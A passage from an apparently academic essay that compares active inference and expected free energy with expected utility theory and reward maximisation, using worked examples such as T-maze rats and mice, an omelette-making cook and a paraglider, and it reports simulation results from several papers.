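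Expected free energy handles the lottery correctly. It averages log-preferences over a forecast that the agent's preferences don't influence, so if the log-preferences match the rewards, the sure reward scores better by 0.5 nats. Generalised free energy is closer to uncorrected conditioning on success, because it allows preferences to shift the agent's forecasts.

The schemes also treat information differently. If the rat in the maze uses its log-preferences as rewards, and the world's chances are held fixed, control as inference scores each move on its own by expected negative reward plus ambiguity. The cue arm scores lowest, at 1.897, against 2.038 for either side arm and 2.590 for the centre. This rat visits the cue too, but only because the signal there is free of noise. If the centre always showed blue, it would also score 1.897, and the rat would have no reason to prefer the cue. Expected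 free energy would still be lower for the cue, at 1.204 against 1.897, because it subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes as well. Millidge and colleagues conclude that active inference lends itself to purposeful exploration, while control as inference explores only through randomness in its actions. They leave open which is better.

Under some assumptions, the schemes can be equivalent or derived from one another. Millidge and colleagues show that active inference is equivalent to KL control when the agent can see every state. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with partly hidden states and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) start from planning as inference and add priors that favour informative plans, which yields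 expected free energy plus a complexity term.

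## Whether a preference distribution and a utility function say the same thing

Most of the results that connect active inference with reward maximisation turn utilities into probabilities as Friston and colleagues did in the waiting game, by exponentiating and normalising them:

$$\tilde{P}(o) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_o e^{\lambda U(o)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive inverse temperature, equal to 1 in the waiting game. Taking logarithms recovers the utility function, $U(o) = (\ln \tilde{P}(o) + \ln Z)/\lambda$. Outcomes with higher utility always receive higher probability, so the ranking of outcomes is the same in both forms. The two forms differ in the scale of their numbers and in how the agent uses them.

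### The scale becomes real

The cook's three omelettes had utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. Multiplying these by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 13 and 5, which describe the same preferences. With $\lambda = 1$, the first set gives preference probabilities of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, while the second gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The difference comes entirely from multiplying by 10, because adding 5 only multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. The cook's ranking of lotteries doesn't determine which of the two distributions is hers.

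Torresan and colleagues say that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. The work is much the same, except that whoever specifies the distribution also has to choose $\lambda$.

The exponentials must also have a finite sum, which is guaranteed only when there are finitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg lottery, which has infinitely many, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize starts at two dollars and doubles with each head. The average prize is infinite, but as Kuhn notes in an appendix, a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of the prize gets an expected utility of 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. This equals the utility of four dollars for certain, so she values the lottery at four dollars. The exponentials of her utilities, however, are the prizes raised to the power $\lambda$, and their sum is infinite, so the formula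 gives her no preference distribution.

Converting a preference distribution into a utility function turns a probability of zero into a utility of minus infinity. The agent would then refuse any action with even the slightest chance of that outcome, which violates the continuity axiom.

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, argue that an event's reward must be a positive multiple of its log-probability if rewards are real numbers, are higher for more probable events, and add up across combined events. Additivity means, for example, that the reward for coffee and a croissant equals the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that one already has the coffee. Their 2011 paper treats the multiplier as a conversion rate between utility and information.

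The theorem depends heavily on the second condition, which assumes the link between probability and desirability that critics such as Gershman dispute. Ortega and Braun have in mind an observer who attributes purposes to a system based on the histories it tends to produce. Such an observer can reasonably call the more likely histories more desirable. The theorem establishes only what form the link must take if it exists.

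### Maximising and matching

Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest expected log-preference. Substituting the exponential formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde{P}(o)\big] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(o)\big] - \ln Z$$

Since $\lambda$ is positive and $Z$ is the same for every action, this agent maximises expected utility. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* calls the method cross-entropy planning. For this agent, the preference distribution is another way to write a utility function, and the choice of $\lambda$ does not affect its actions.

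The divergence objective also takes account of the entropy of the predicted distribution:

$$D_{KL}\big(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(o)\big) = \ln Z - \lambda\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[U(o)\big] + \frac{1}{\lambda}H\big(Q(o \mid a)\big)\Big]$$

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising expected utility plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of the outcomes. Each nat of entropy counts as much as $1/\lambda$ units of utility, so $\lambda$ now affects the choice.

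Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, illustrate the difference with a preference distribution that has two humps. They let an optimiser shape the predicted distribution freely, using each objective in turn. Maximising expected log-preference squeezed the prediction into a sharp spike at the highest point of the preference distribution. Minimising the divergence reproduced both humps almost exactly. An agent of the second kind that prefers tea to coffee by three to one would ideally drink coffee a quarter of the time, while a maximiser would always drink tea. (Millidge and colleagues suggest that this could explain some human choices.)

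The entropy term measures how uncertain the agent is about what will happen, so it is only partly accurate to describe it as keeping options open, as Kuhn and many other supporters of active inference do. An agent can be very uncertain about the outcome and still have no further choice, like a traveller who has boarded a train to an unknown destination.

### A sure thing against nine chances in ten

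The cook assigns a preference of 0.9 to an intact omelette and 0.1 to a ruined one. She can use an egg from a new carton, which guarantees an intact omelette, or one from an old carton, in which one egg in ten is rotten. The table gives each choice a score in nats, where lower is better.

| Objective | Intact for certain | Intact nine times in ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected −ln P̃(o) | 0.105 | 0.325 | Certain |
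| Divergence | 0.105 | 0 | Nine in ten |
| Expected free energy, chance in the hidden state | 0.105 | 0 | Nine in ten |
| Expected free energy, chance in the outcome | 0.105 | 0.325 | Certain |

Under the divergence objective, the cook picks the old carton because its outcomes match her preference distribution exactly. She gives up 0.220 nats of expected log-preference and gains 0.325 nats of entropy. But the old carton's outcome is never better than the new one's, and one time in ten it is worse.

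No utility function that ranks intact above ruined can reproduce this choice. The independence axiom also rules it out, because if intact is better than ruined, a certain intact omelette must be better than a 90% chance of an intact one and a 10% chance of a ruined one. Under the axiom, the value of a lottery is an average of outcome values fixed in advance, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy is not an average of this kind. Ortega and colleagues draw the same contrast between expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities, and their free energy functional, which is not.

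The cook's choice depends on the scale of her utilities. If we double them all, an economist would say that her preferences had not changed, but her odds of nine to one become 81 to one. The new carton's divergence from her preference distribution is then 0.012 nats and the old one's is 0.127, so she takes the new carton.

The result also depends on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. Suppose an intact omelette can have three shapes, all equally likely and equally good, and the formula makes each shape nine times as probable as a ruined omelette. The new carton now has a divergence of 0.036 nats and the old one 0.041, so the cook again switches to the new carton, because of a distinction she doesn't care about. The modeller could prevent this by dividing the original 0.9 among the three shapes, but the preference probabilities would then depend on the number of shapes as well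 as on the utilities.

Expected free energy can equal either the divergence or the expected negative log-preference, depending on the source of the randomness. With the old carton, the randomness is in a hidden state, the condition of the egg, which the omelette reveals. Ambiguity is therefore zero, and expected free energy equals the divergence. Suppose instead that all the eggs are fresh but the stove burns one omelette in ten at random. The omelette then tells the cook nothing about any hidden state, so the 0.325 nats of entropy count as ambiguity. Expected free energy now equals the expected negative log-preference, and she avoids the stove.

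A modeller can move the stove from one row of the table to the other without changing the stove or the cook's preferences. If the model includes a hidden state for whether the flame will flare up, the burnt omelette reveals that state, the ambiguity disappears, and the cook prefers the unreliable stove to a reliable one. The choice of hidden states therefore helps determine what an agent that minimises expected free energy will do, even when those states have no value to it and it can't influence them. This also makes it hard to treat expected free energy as an approximation to either of the other scores. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* finds that it isn't consistently an upper or a lower bound on either.

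We could try to save the equivalence by letting utility depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on outcomes. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, rewrites active inference as a problem in which the agent is rewarded for being in certain belief states. The log-preference part of the reward is an average over hidden states, as in a standard POMDP, but the information gain is not, because it is nonlinear in the belief probabilities. Such an agent still maximises a utility function, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to outcomes alone, would not produce that function because it also depends on the agent's own uncertainty.

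### Whether active inference contains expected utility

Some supporters of active inference say that expected utility theory is a special case of it. Kuhn calls this the subsumption thesis and quotes one paper's claim that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". He thinks this matters a great deal for economics because the standard account of welfare aggregates over individuals who maximise expected utility. If expected utility maximisation covered only a small part of good decision-making, advice on economic policy would need a new foundation.

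Kuhn objects that the proofs of subsumption equate utility with reward. Economists usually apply a utility function to the reward, so that a second thousand dollars can be worth less than the first. An agent whose utility curve flattens is risk-averse and will accept a lower average reward to avoid a gamble.

His example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains with a chasm between them. The first path takes her to a height of 1 kilometre with probability 0.6, and the second to 1.5 kilometres with probability 0.4. Otherwise she ends up in the chasm, at height zero. The average height is 0.6 kilometres on either path. If her utility is the square root of the height, the first path has an expected utility of 0.600 and the second 0.490, so she takes the first, which is safer, while a risk-lover would take the second.

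Kuhn's active inference agent has preferences proportional to the exponential of the height in kilometres. Each path has an entropy of 0.673 nats, so each scores 0.6 + 0.673 = 1.273 before we subtract the constant $\ln Z$. The agent is therefore indifferent between the paths. Kuhn concludes that a suitable expected utility agent can be more careful than an active inference agent.

The tie arises because he chose numbers that make both the average heights and the entropies equal. If we put the square root of the height into the preference distribution, the active inference agent also chooses the safer mountain. Kuhn accepts that agent-specific utilities would reconcile the two theories, but he doubts that active inference can allow them, given its aim of deriving behaviour from physics. But its supporters have already allowed them. The 2019 comparison with reinforcement learning, *Active Inference*,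 describes the reward of an outcome as a feature of the creature that observes it, not of the environment.

A third path that leads to a height of 1.2 kilometres for certain makes the example more damaging. This path scores only 1.2 because it has no entropy, so the active inference agent rejects it in favour of a path that reaches 1 kilometre at best and ends in a chasm four times in ten. No utility function that increases with height, whether risk-averse or risk-loving, would lead to that choice.

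If we measure height in metres instead, the certain path scores 1,200 and the other two about 601, so the agent takes the certain path. Kuhn says that the two theories prescribe the same behaviour only if utility is a positive affine transformation of reward, meaning a positive multiple of it plus a constant. But this condition isn't sufficient with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, because changing from kilometres to metres is such a transformation and it changes the agent's choice. Adding a constant doesn't affect the choice, but any multiplier other than 1 has to be offset by a change in $\lambda$.

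### The bridge through bounded rationality

Kuhn then looks for a version of expected utility theory that does agree with active inference, and he finds it in information-theoretic bounded rationality. His bounded agent scores an action by applying the free energy functional to the resulting states:

$$F(a) = \sum_s Q(s \mid a)\,U(s) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_s Q(s \mid a) \ln \frac{Q(s \mid a)}{Q_0(s)}$$

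Here $Q_0(s)$ is the default distribution over states, which we assume is the same for every action, and $\lambda$ plays the role that $\alpha$ played for the commuter. If the agent could choose $Q$ freely, it would choose the Gibbs distribution, which Kuhn adopts as the preference distribution:

$$\tilde{P}(s) = \frac{Q_0(s)\,e^{\lambda U(s)}}{Z}$$

Solving for utility gives

$$U(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\big[\ln \tilde{P}(s) - \ln Q_0(s) + \ln Z\big]$$

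Kuhn's appendix leaves out the term $\ln Q_0(s)$ at this step. With the term restored, it cancels the default in the information cost when we put the utility back into the score:

$$F(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\ln Z - D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(s)\big)\Big]$$

The best action is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from the preference distribution. When the agent can see every state, expected free energy equals this divergence, so the best action is the same under both theories.

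The Gibbs distribution is the exponential translation from the start of this section when the default is even. With an uneven default, it may not preserve the ranking of utilities, as when the commuter's habit made the bus more likely than the train despite the train's higher utility. The link therefore depends on merging goals and defaults, which Gottwald and Braun object to in active inference.

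The equivalence also depends on the default being the same for every action. Kuhn assumes that the preference distribution doesn't depend on the action, but he writes the default as if it did, and describes it in terms of the world's transition probabilities. If the default does vary with the action, so does $Z$, which then no longer drops out.

In the paraglider example, suppose each path's default is its true chances, and the agent can shift those chances at an information cost. With height in kilometres as utility and $\lambda = 1$, its best score for each path is $\ln Z$, which is 0.709 for the first mountain and 0.872 for the second. This agent prefers the taller mountain, whereas the active inference agent was indifferent. If the agent can't shift the chances, the information cost is zero and it maximises expected utility.

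Even when the two agents share a default, they control different things. The commuter chose the probabilities of her own actions, so she could match her Gibbs distribution exactly. The paraglider can only choose a path, and the outcome then depends on the mountain. With height as utility, her preference distribution gives 0.33 to the first summit, 0.55 to the second and 0.12 to the chasm. The outcome distribution of each path diverges from this by 0.831 nats. Tossing a coin to choose between the paths would reduce the divergence to 0.474 nats, if that counted as an action.

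For the commuter, the information cost measured the effort of moving away from a habit, but for the paraglider it measures how far the probabilities of outcomes on the mountain differ from a default that may have nothing to do with deliberation. The two scores rank actions in the same order under the stated assumptions, but this gives no reason to think that a person who runs short of time will start to match a preference distribution over outcomes.

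When some states are hidden, Kuhn extends the preference distribution to states and outcomes together. The derivation is simplest if the agent prefers certain states and expects each state to produce outcomes in the usual way, so that the joint preference is $\tilde{P}(s)P(o \mid s)$. The same outcome map then appears in the prediction and in the preference, and it cancels:

$$D_{KL}\big(Q(o, s \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(s)P(o \mid s)\big) = D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(s)\big)$$

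The right-hand side is the risk over states. Expected free energy for the same goal adds ambiguity to that risk, so only the active inference agent avoids states that produce noisy outcomes.

Kuhn starts from preferences over outcomes and reaches the same difference by adding the agent's posterior belief about the hidden state. But that posterior depends on the action, so the joint preference is no longer fixed. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) also identifies the entropy of the agent's inputs, given their causes, as the difference between a joint divergence and expected free energy.

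### When preferences are sharp enough

The usual defence is that matching and maximising give the same results if the agent's preferences are strong. The 2019 comparison, *Active Inference*, tested something close to this on a three-by-three grid representing a frozen lake. One of two squares holds a frisbee and the other a hole, and the agent has 15 moves to reach the frisbee. The experimenters converted rewards into log-preferences. For example, a reward of −100 became −ln 5, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ at about 0.016 per point.

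With 100 points for the frisbee and no other rewards, the active inference agent averaged 99.50 points and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent averaged 99.74, and both took about three moves. With only a penalty for falling into the hole, both agents avoided the two squares where it could be until time ran out, and scored zero. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can be seen as a special case of active inference.

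This early experiment could not test the difference between matching and maximising. The moves almost always worked, so for an agent that knew where the frisbee was, the results of any plan were nearly certain and their entropy was close to zero. The paper attributes the agents' similar behaviour to the environment and its rewards. In another test, the experimenters moved the frisbee several times, and active inference scored 98.90 against 64.39. But they had given the active inference agent a model with two possible locations, and they accept that a reinforcement learning agent with a better model might do as well.

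*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* isolates the effect of chance better. It compares a planner that maximises expected reward with one that adds an entropy term, which favours uncertainty about the next state. When every move has only one possible result, the two are the same algorithm. In Wumpus World, a grid with hidden pits, a monster and some gold, the agent's moves sometimes slip. Over 1,000 episodes there, the reward maximiser succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time and the planner with the entropy term 24.0 per cent. An entropy term can help when moves have uncertain results, even though it leads the cook to the wrong carton.

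Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give the defence a mathematical form. They assume that the agent knows the rules of its world and infers hidden states exactly. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the most entropy in its future states, less any ambiguity. (Their result for the standard way of choosing actions covers only one step ahead, and longer plans raise a separate problem.)

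Under the divergence objective, an agent with finite $\lambda$ gives up at most $(\ln n)/\lambda$ of expected utility in exchange for a wider spread of outcomes, because entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of outcomes $n$. With the cook's three omelettes and $\lambda = 100$, she would lose at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the choice between the cartons, where an intact omelette has utility 1 and a ruined one has utility 0, she takes the certain egg once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.25 or, equivalently, once her odds exceed about 26 to one.

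But $\lambda$ has to stay finite. If we take the limit first and give the large omelette a preference of 1, a ruined omelette and a small one both have a preference of 0. Cracking the doubtful egg may ruin the omelette and leaving it out produces a small one, so both of the cook's original options have infinite divergence and she has no basis for choosing between them. A designer who wants a maximiser therefore can't assign all the probability to the goal unless some action is certain to reach it.

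The defence shows that an active inference agent with a large enough $\lambda$ can match an expected utility maximiser's choices to any accuracy we like. It supports the subsumption thesis less well, because the match comes from making every other term, including the information gain in expected free energy, negligible relative to expected utility. The rat in the maze visited the cue arm when its preferences were mild, but gambled on a side arm once we had doubled its log-preferences. A rat with preferences sharp enough to make it a reward maximiser would also skip the cue, unless it planned far enough ahead for visiting the cue first to increase its expected total reward.

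## Whether information is worth seeking for its own sake

A rat with sharp preferences that looks only one move ahead skips the cue arm, because the cue itself gives it nothing it wants. The rat may still go there if it chooses by expected free energy, which counts the information it will gain as valuable in itself. Decision theorists, by contrast, value information only for the better choices it allows.

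### The price of an answer

Ronald Howard quantified this view in 1966. As Wei recounts, he defined the value of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to have a clairvoyant remove her uncertainty.

Suppose the cook could ask a clairvoyant whether her egg is fresh. She would crack it if it was fresh and leave it if it was rotten, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Without the answer, her expected utility is 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.08. Putting the egg in water is a less reliable test. If she cracks the egg when it sinks and leaves it when it floats, her expected utility is 0.946, so the test is worth 0.046.

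A free test can't have negative value, because the cook can ignore the result, but it can have zero value. If a small omelette were worth only 0.5, she would crack the egg even after seeing it float, since cracking it would still have an expected utility of 0.53. The test would then be worth nothing to her, because no result would change what she does.

The information gain is 0.113 nats in both cases, which is her entropy before the test (0.325) minus her average entropy after it (0.212). The gain depends on her beliefs and the test's reliability, not on what she can do with the result.

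### The mouse in the T-maze

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) compares the two views in a simulation. A mouse looks for cheese in a T-maze with the same layout as the rat's. It has two moves and, like the rat, can't leave the left or right arm after entering it. Finding the cheese has a utility of 6, choosing the wrong arm −6, and everything else 0.

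Sajid and colleagues ran 50 trials with each of three mice, none of which could learn from one trial to the next. The mouse that minimised expected free energy always visited the cue and then went to the arm it indicated. The mouse that maximised information gain alone also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre. The mouse that maximised expected utility was as likely to wait in the centre as to visit the cue because, the researchers explain, it "does not care about the information inferred". When it waited, it had to guess which arm to choose.

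Kuhn replies that the agent should care about the information because it leads to cheese. With a reward of 1 for the right arm and −1 for the wrong one, a blind guess is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Visiting the cue and then going to the correct arm is worth 1. An agent that compares these two lotteries goes to the cue even if it gets no bonus for curiosity.

The two sides are counting different things as plans. The simulated mice chose among ten fixed pairs of moves, such as "cue, then left". That plan finds the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is zero, like that of the other nine. Kuhn's agent considers "cue, then whichever arm it indicates", which is not one of the ten. The simulation therefore shows what happens to an expected-utility agent that can't plan to use the cue. (Even then, the utilities don't explain everything. If all ten plans tie, the mouse should sometimes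 have gone straight to an arm, and it never did.)

Kuhn also discusses a version in which the mouse can leave a wrong arm and collects a reward on each move. A blind guess brings a total of 2 or 0, while visiting the cue first brings 1 for certain. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, and an agent whose utility curve flattens prefers the cue. A wrong guess reveals the location of the reward just as well as the cue does, so the risk-neutral agent's indifference doesn't mean that it ignores information.

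### Planning as if nothing will be learned

Wei's analysis extends this point to standard expected free energy in general. When the agent scores a plan, it predicts how the world will change but not how its future observations will revise its beliefs. Engineers call such a forecast open-loop. The agent still updates its beliefs from observations as it acts, so the omission affects only its planning.

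Wei compares the active inference agent with two others whose only objective is reward. One follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected total reward while accounting for everything the agent will learn later. The other is a naive planner with an open-loop forecast. The active inference agent uses the same forecast but adds information gain to the reward.

The table shows how the three differ in the rat's maze. It gives the total score of each two-move plan (lower is better), using the same numbers as before and assuming that a side arm produces a fresh outcome on every move.

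| Two-move plan | Open-loop, preferences only | Open-loop, with information gain | Learning foreseen, preferences only | Learning foreseen, with information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then a side arm | 3.610 | 2.549 | 2.584 | 1.891 |
| Cue, then stay | 3.794 | 2.408 | 3.794 | 3.101 |
| Side arm, then stay | 3.427 | 2.690 | 3.427 | 2.912 |
| Centre, then a side arm | 3.610 | 3.242 | 3.610 | 3.242 |

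The naive planner (first column of scores) goes straight to a side arm. The Bayes-optimal rat (third column) visits the cue first, because it knows it can then pick the better arm. It would do so however sharp its preferences were, since multiplying all the log-preferences by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking in that column.

The active inference rat, in the second column, also visits the cue first, but the plan it rates highest is to stay there. Its forecast leaves out what it will learn from the first look, so it expects to learn the same fact again on the second move. Once it sees the colour, it makes a new plan and heads for the correct arm. (The standard rat in Parr and Friston's simulation also expected to stay at the cue.) The information term makes up for the missing foresight on the first move, the one that matters here.

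Wei tries to show that this happens more generally, by limiting how much reward each planner can lose compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. Let $J$ be expected total reward, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. The limits are:

$$J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{naive}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I$$

$$J_{\text{optimal}} - J_{\text{EFE}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\, I$$

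Here $I$ is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. $C$ is an upper limit on the ratio of how often the planner gets into any given situation to how often the Bayes-optimal agent does, so it is at least 1. $\epsilon$ measures how far the planner's valuations disagree with the Bayes-optimal agent's choices. The active inference agent's limit is lower by the final term, which grows with the information gain.

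An agent with a smaller upper bound on its loss may still lose more, and these bounds, which Wei calls conservative, are very loose. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −3 and 0, and an information gain of 2 nats per step, the bound is 1,080 for the naive planner and 1,040 for the active inference agent, even when $C$ is set to 1 and $\epsilon$ to 0 to make the bounds as tight as possible. But with these rewards no agent can lose more than 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, however badly it plans. Both bounds are far above that maximum, so we can't infer from the difference between them which agent does better.

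The theorem also assumes that the agent gains at least 2 nats of information on every step. Wei needs this assumption because the proof replaces $\sqrt{2I}$ with $I$, which is valid only when $I$ is at least 2. A gain of 2 nats requires at least eight distinguishable observations, and the agent would have to learn that much on every step, indefinitely. The T-maze provides at most 0.693 nats, and only once. Wei notes that in many realistic problems the agents learn the hidden facts within a few steps, after which all three behave much alike.

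Two further assumptions concern the agents. The first is that preferences are strong enough that the expected benefit of a new observation outweighs the loss of having less left to learn. The second is that the active inference agent's valuations fit the Bayes-optimal agent's choices at least as well as the naive planner's do, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to prove. The structure of the two forecasts, which anyone can check in a small maze, supports Wei's interpretation more than the bounds do.

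### Planning to use what one learns

If the forecast is the problem, an alternative to adding an information bonus is to improve the forecast. Da Costa and colleagues found that, in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, which shows why a better forecast is needed.

The standard scheme fails on longer plans even when the agent can see every state, because it scores fixed sequences of moves. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. Suppose the short route is worth 1 through the open passage and 0 through the blocked one, while a longer, safe route is worth 0.6. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" are each worth 0.5 on average, so an agent that compares fixed sequences takes the safe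 route. But an agent on the short route could see which passage was open and take it, so entering is really worth 1. Replanning after every move doesn't help, because the mistake is in the first move.

Sophisticated inference, which Friston and others introduced in 2021, fixes this by working backwards. The agent first decides what it would do in each situation it might face at the last step. It then scores each earlier action on the assumption that it will choose well later:

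$$G(a_t \mid s_t) = D_{KL}\big(Q(s_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)\,\|\,\tilde{P}(s_{t+1})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a} G(a \mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

With sharp enough preferences, sophisticated inference becomes backward induction. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it then maximises reward over any finite number of steps. When some states are hidden, the result also requires exact inference. The published version uses approximations to save computation, so the reward it earns depends on how accurate they are.

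This improvement removes the original reason for the information term. Once an agent foresees its own learning, its log-preferences alone lead it to the Bayes-optimal choice, as in the table's third column of scores. Adding information gain counts the benefits of learning twice, once through the better choices it allows and once for the learning itself. Wei shows that an agent with preferences proportional to $e^{\lambda U(o)}$ in effect maximises expected utility plus $1/\lambda$ times the information gain. If $\lambda$ is too low, the agent may pursue information at the expense of its task.

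For example, suppose an agent can either eat a meal, with a utility of 1, or shuffle a pack of 52 cards and look at the top one, with a utility of 0. Looking at the card gains the agent ln 52, or about 3.95, nats of information. If $\lambda$ is below 3.95, the agent shuffles instead of eating, and keeps doing so because each shuffle gives it something new to learn. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same utilities would eat the meal.

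An agent with a utility function can still want knowledge. Wei describes active sensing models, in which the agent's reward depends on how certain it will be after its next observation. Such a model suits a robot that has to map an area. The robot has no reason to shuffle the cards, since it is just as certain of the top card if it leaves the pack alone. It is rewarded for being certain, whereas expected free energy rewards becoming certain, which an agent can keep repeating by making itself uncertain again.

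### Whether the term follows from minimising free energy

Defenders of active inference could answer that the information term follows from minimising free energy in the future and was never meant as a repair. But Parr and Friston's argument for this left open which formula applies to future observations, and whether the agent seeks information for its own sake depends on that formula.

When an agent makes sense of an observation it already has, the belief in the free energy formula is the one it holds after seeing that observation. Expected free energy instead uses $Q(s \mid a)$, the belief it holds before the future observation arrives. The two choices differ by exactly the information gain:

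$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o, a) - \ln P(o, s)\big] - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(s \mid o, a)}{Q(s \mid a)}\right]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

If inference is exact, the first term on the right equals the expected negative log-preference. An agent that minimised only this term would be minimising a kind of expected free energy, but it would not seek information for its own sake. The information bonus therefore depends on which belief the theorist puts into the formula. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) raised this problem in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and argued that the most natural extension of free energy into the future even discourages exploration.

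Other theorists derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that persist over time. Wei points out that this derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations have the same entropy, and that nobody has settled whether real environments satisfy this condition.

Nuijten and colleagues obtain the information-seeking term another way, by adding three epistemic priors to planning as inference. One favours plans that could lead to many different states, another favours states that produce clear observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent can learn about the model's parameters.

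Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed their priors to produce expected free energy. The priors are unusual because the agent has to calculate them from the same posterior that they help to determine. They change whenever the agent's uncertainty changes, and they don't describe the world, the agent's wants or its habits. The construction shows that an agent can seek information through ordinary inference, which lets designers use standard algorithms, but it doesn't show that every agent that minimises free energy will be curious.

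### Removing the information term

Three 2026 papers by Nuijten and de Vries, one of them with van de Laar, test what the information term does in practice. In the first, Nuijten and colleagues ran planners through 200 episodes of a T-maze. Every planner with the term visited the cue and found the reward each time. Two planners without it never visited the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes. As in the experiment by Sajid and colleagues, the planners without the term chose among sequences of moves that couldn't depend on what the cue showed.

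Nuijten and de Vries used a harder test to separate curiosity from the ability to react. Their Reactivity Maze has a ring of five rooms, and one of two rooms is the goal. Reaching the goal scores 1, ending in the wrong room scores −1, and a safe dead end, which is always available, scores 0.33. A cue reveals the goal, but the agent then lands in a random room, so its next move must depend on where it is. They ran each planner for 100 episodes.

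| Planner | Information term | Later moves can depend on the state | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Standard expected free energy | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Epistemic priors, moves independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Planning as inference, corrected for luck | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
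| Planning as inference, uncorrected | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The fourth planner is the most instructive. It always went to the cue but almost never benefited, because its objective rewarded information but it couldn't plan to act on what it learned. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that an agent needs both the information term and the ability to plan later moves that depend on what happens.

The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The cue adds nothing for the planner that Nuijten and de Vries corrected for luck, because its later moves can depend directly on which room is the goal, whether or not it has seen the cue. They intend this to represent what the cue might reveal, but it amounts to assuming that the goal will be known later anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that reward alone gives an agent no reason to visit the cue. Wei describes the same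 fault in older planning methods, which assume that every hidden state will become visible on the next step and so never gather information.

The naive planner in the rat's maze made the opposite mistake by assuming it would never learn anything. A Bayes-optimal planner makes neither mistake. It expects to know the goal only if it visits the cue, and it goes there because the visit leads to a reward of 1, compared with 0.33 for the dead end. The experiment doesn't include such a planner, so it can't show that an agent that plans well for reward also needs an information bonus.

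The 12 per cent figure for standard expected free energy also needs some caution. The same method reached the goal in 61 per cent of episodes in a nearly identical maze in the first paper, and the second paper doesn't explain the drop.

Nuijten and colleagues also tried a task in which exploring and pursuing the goal mostly coincide. In DoorKey, an agent that sees only the nine squares around it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. Planners with and without the epistemic priors each succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes. The planner with the priors took 30.7 steps on average and the one without them took 27.3, so the priors brought no benefit and may have slowed the planner slightly.

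The strongest evidence for the term comes from agents that have to learn how their world works. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries gave an agent no initial data and four control problems, including swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. The agent trained neural networks to predict the results of its actions, tracked how uncertain those predictions were, and planned a limited number of steps ahead. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal. They repeated each problem with ten random seeds and measured the share of time the agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode.

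| Problem | With information gain | Without it | Best-tuned exploration bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The column for the exploration bonus shows PETS, a standard method that plans with several neural networks. Nuijten and de Vries added a bonus for actions on which the networks disagreed, and picked the best weight for each problem separately. (They chose the measure in the table after the runs, having first planned to count successful episodes. The counts support most of the same comparisons.)

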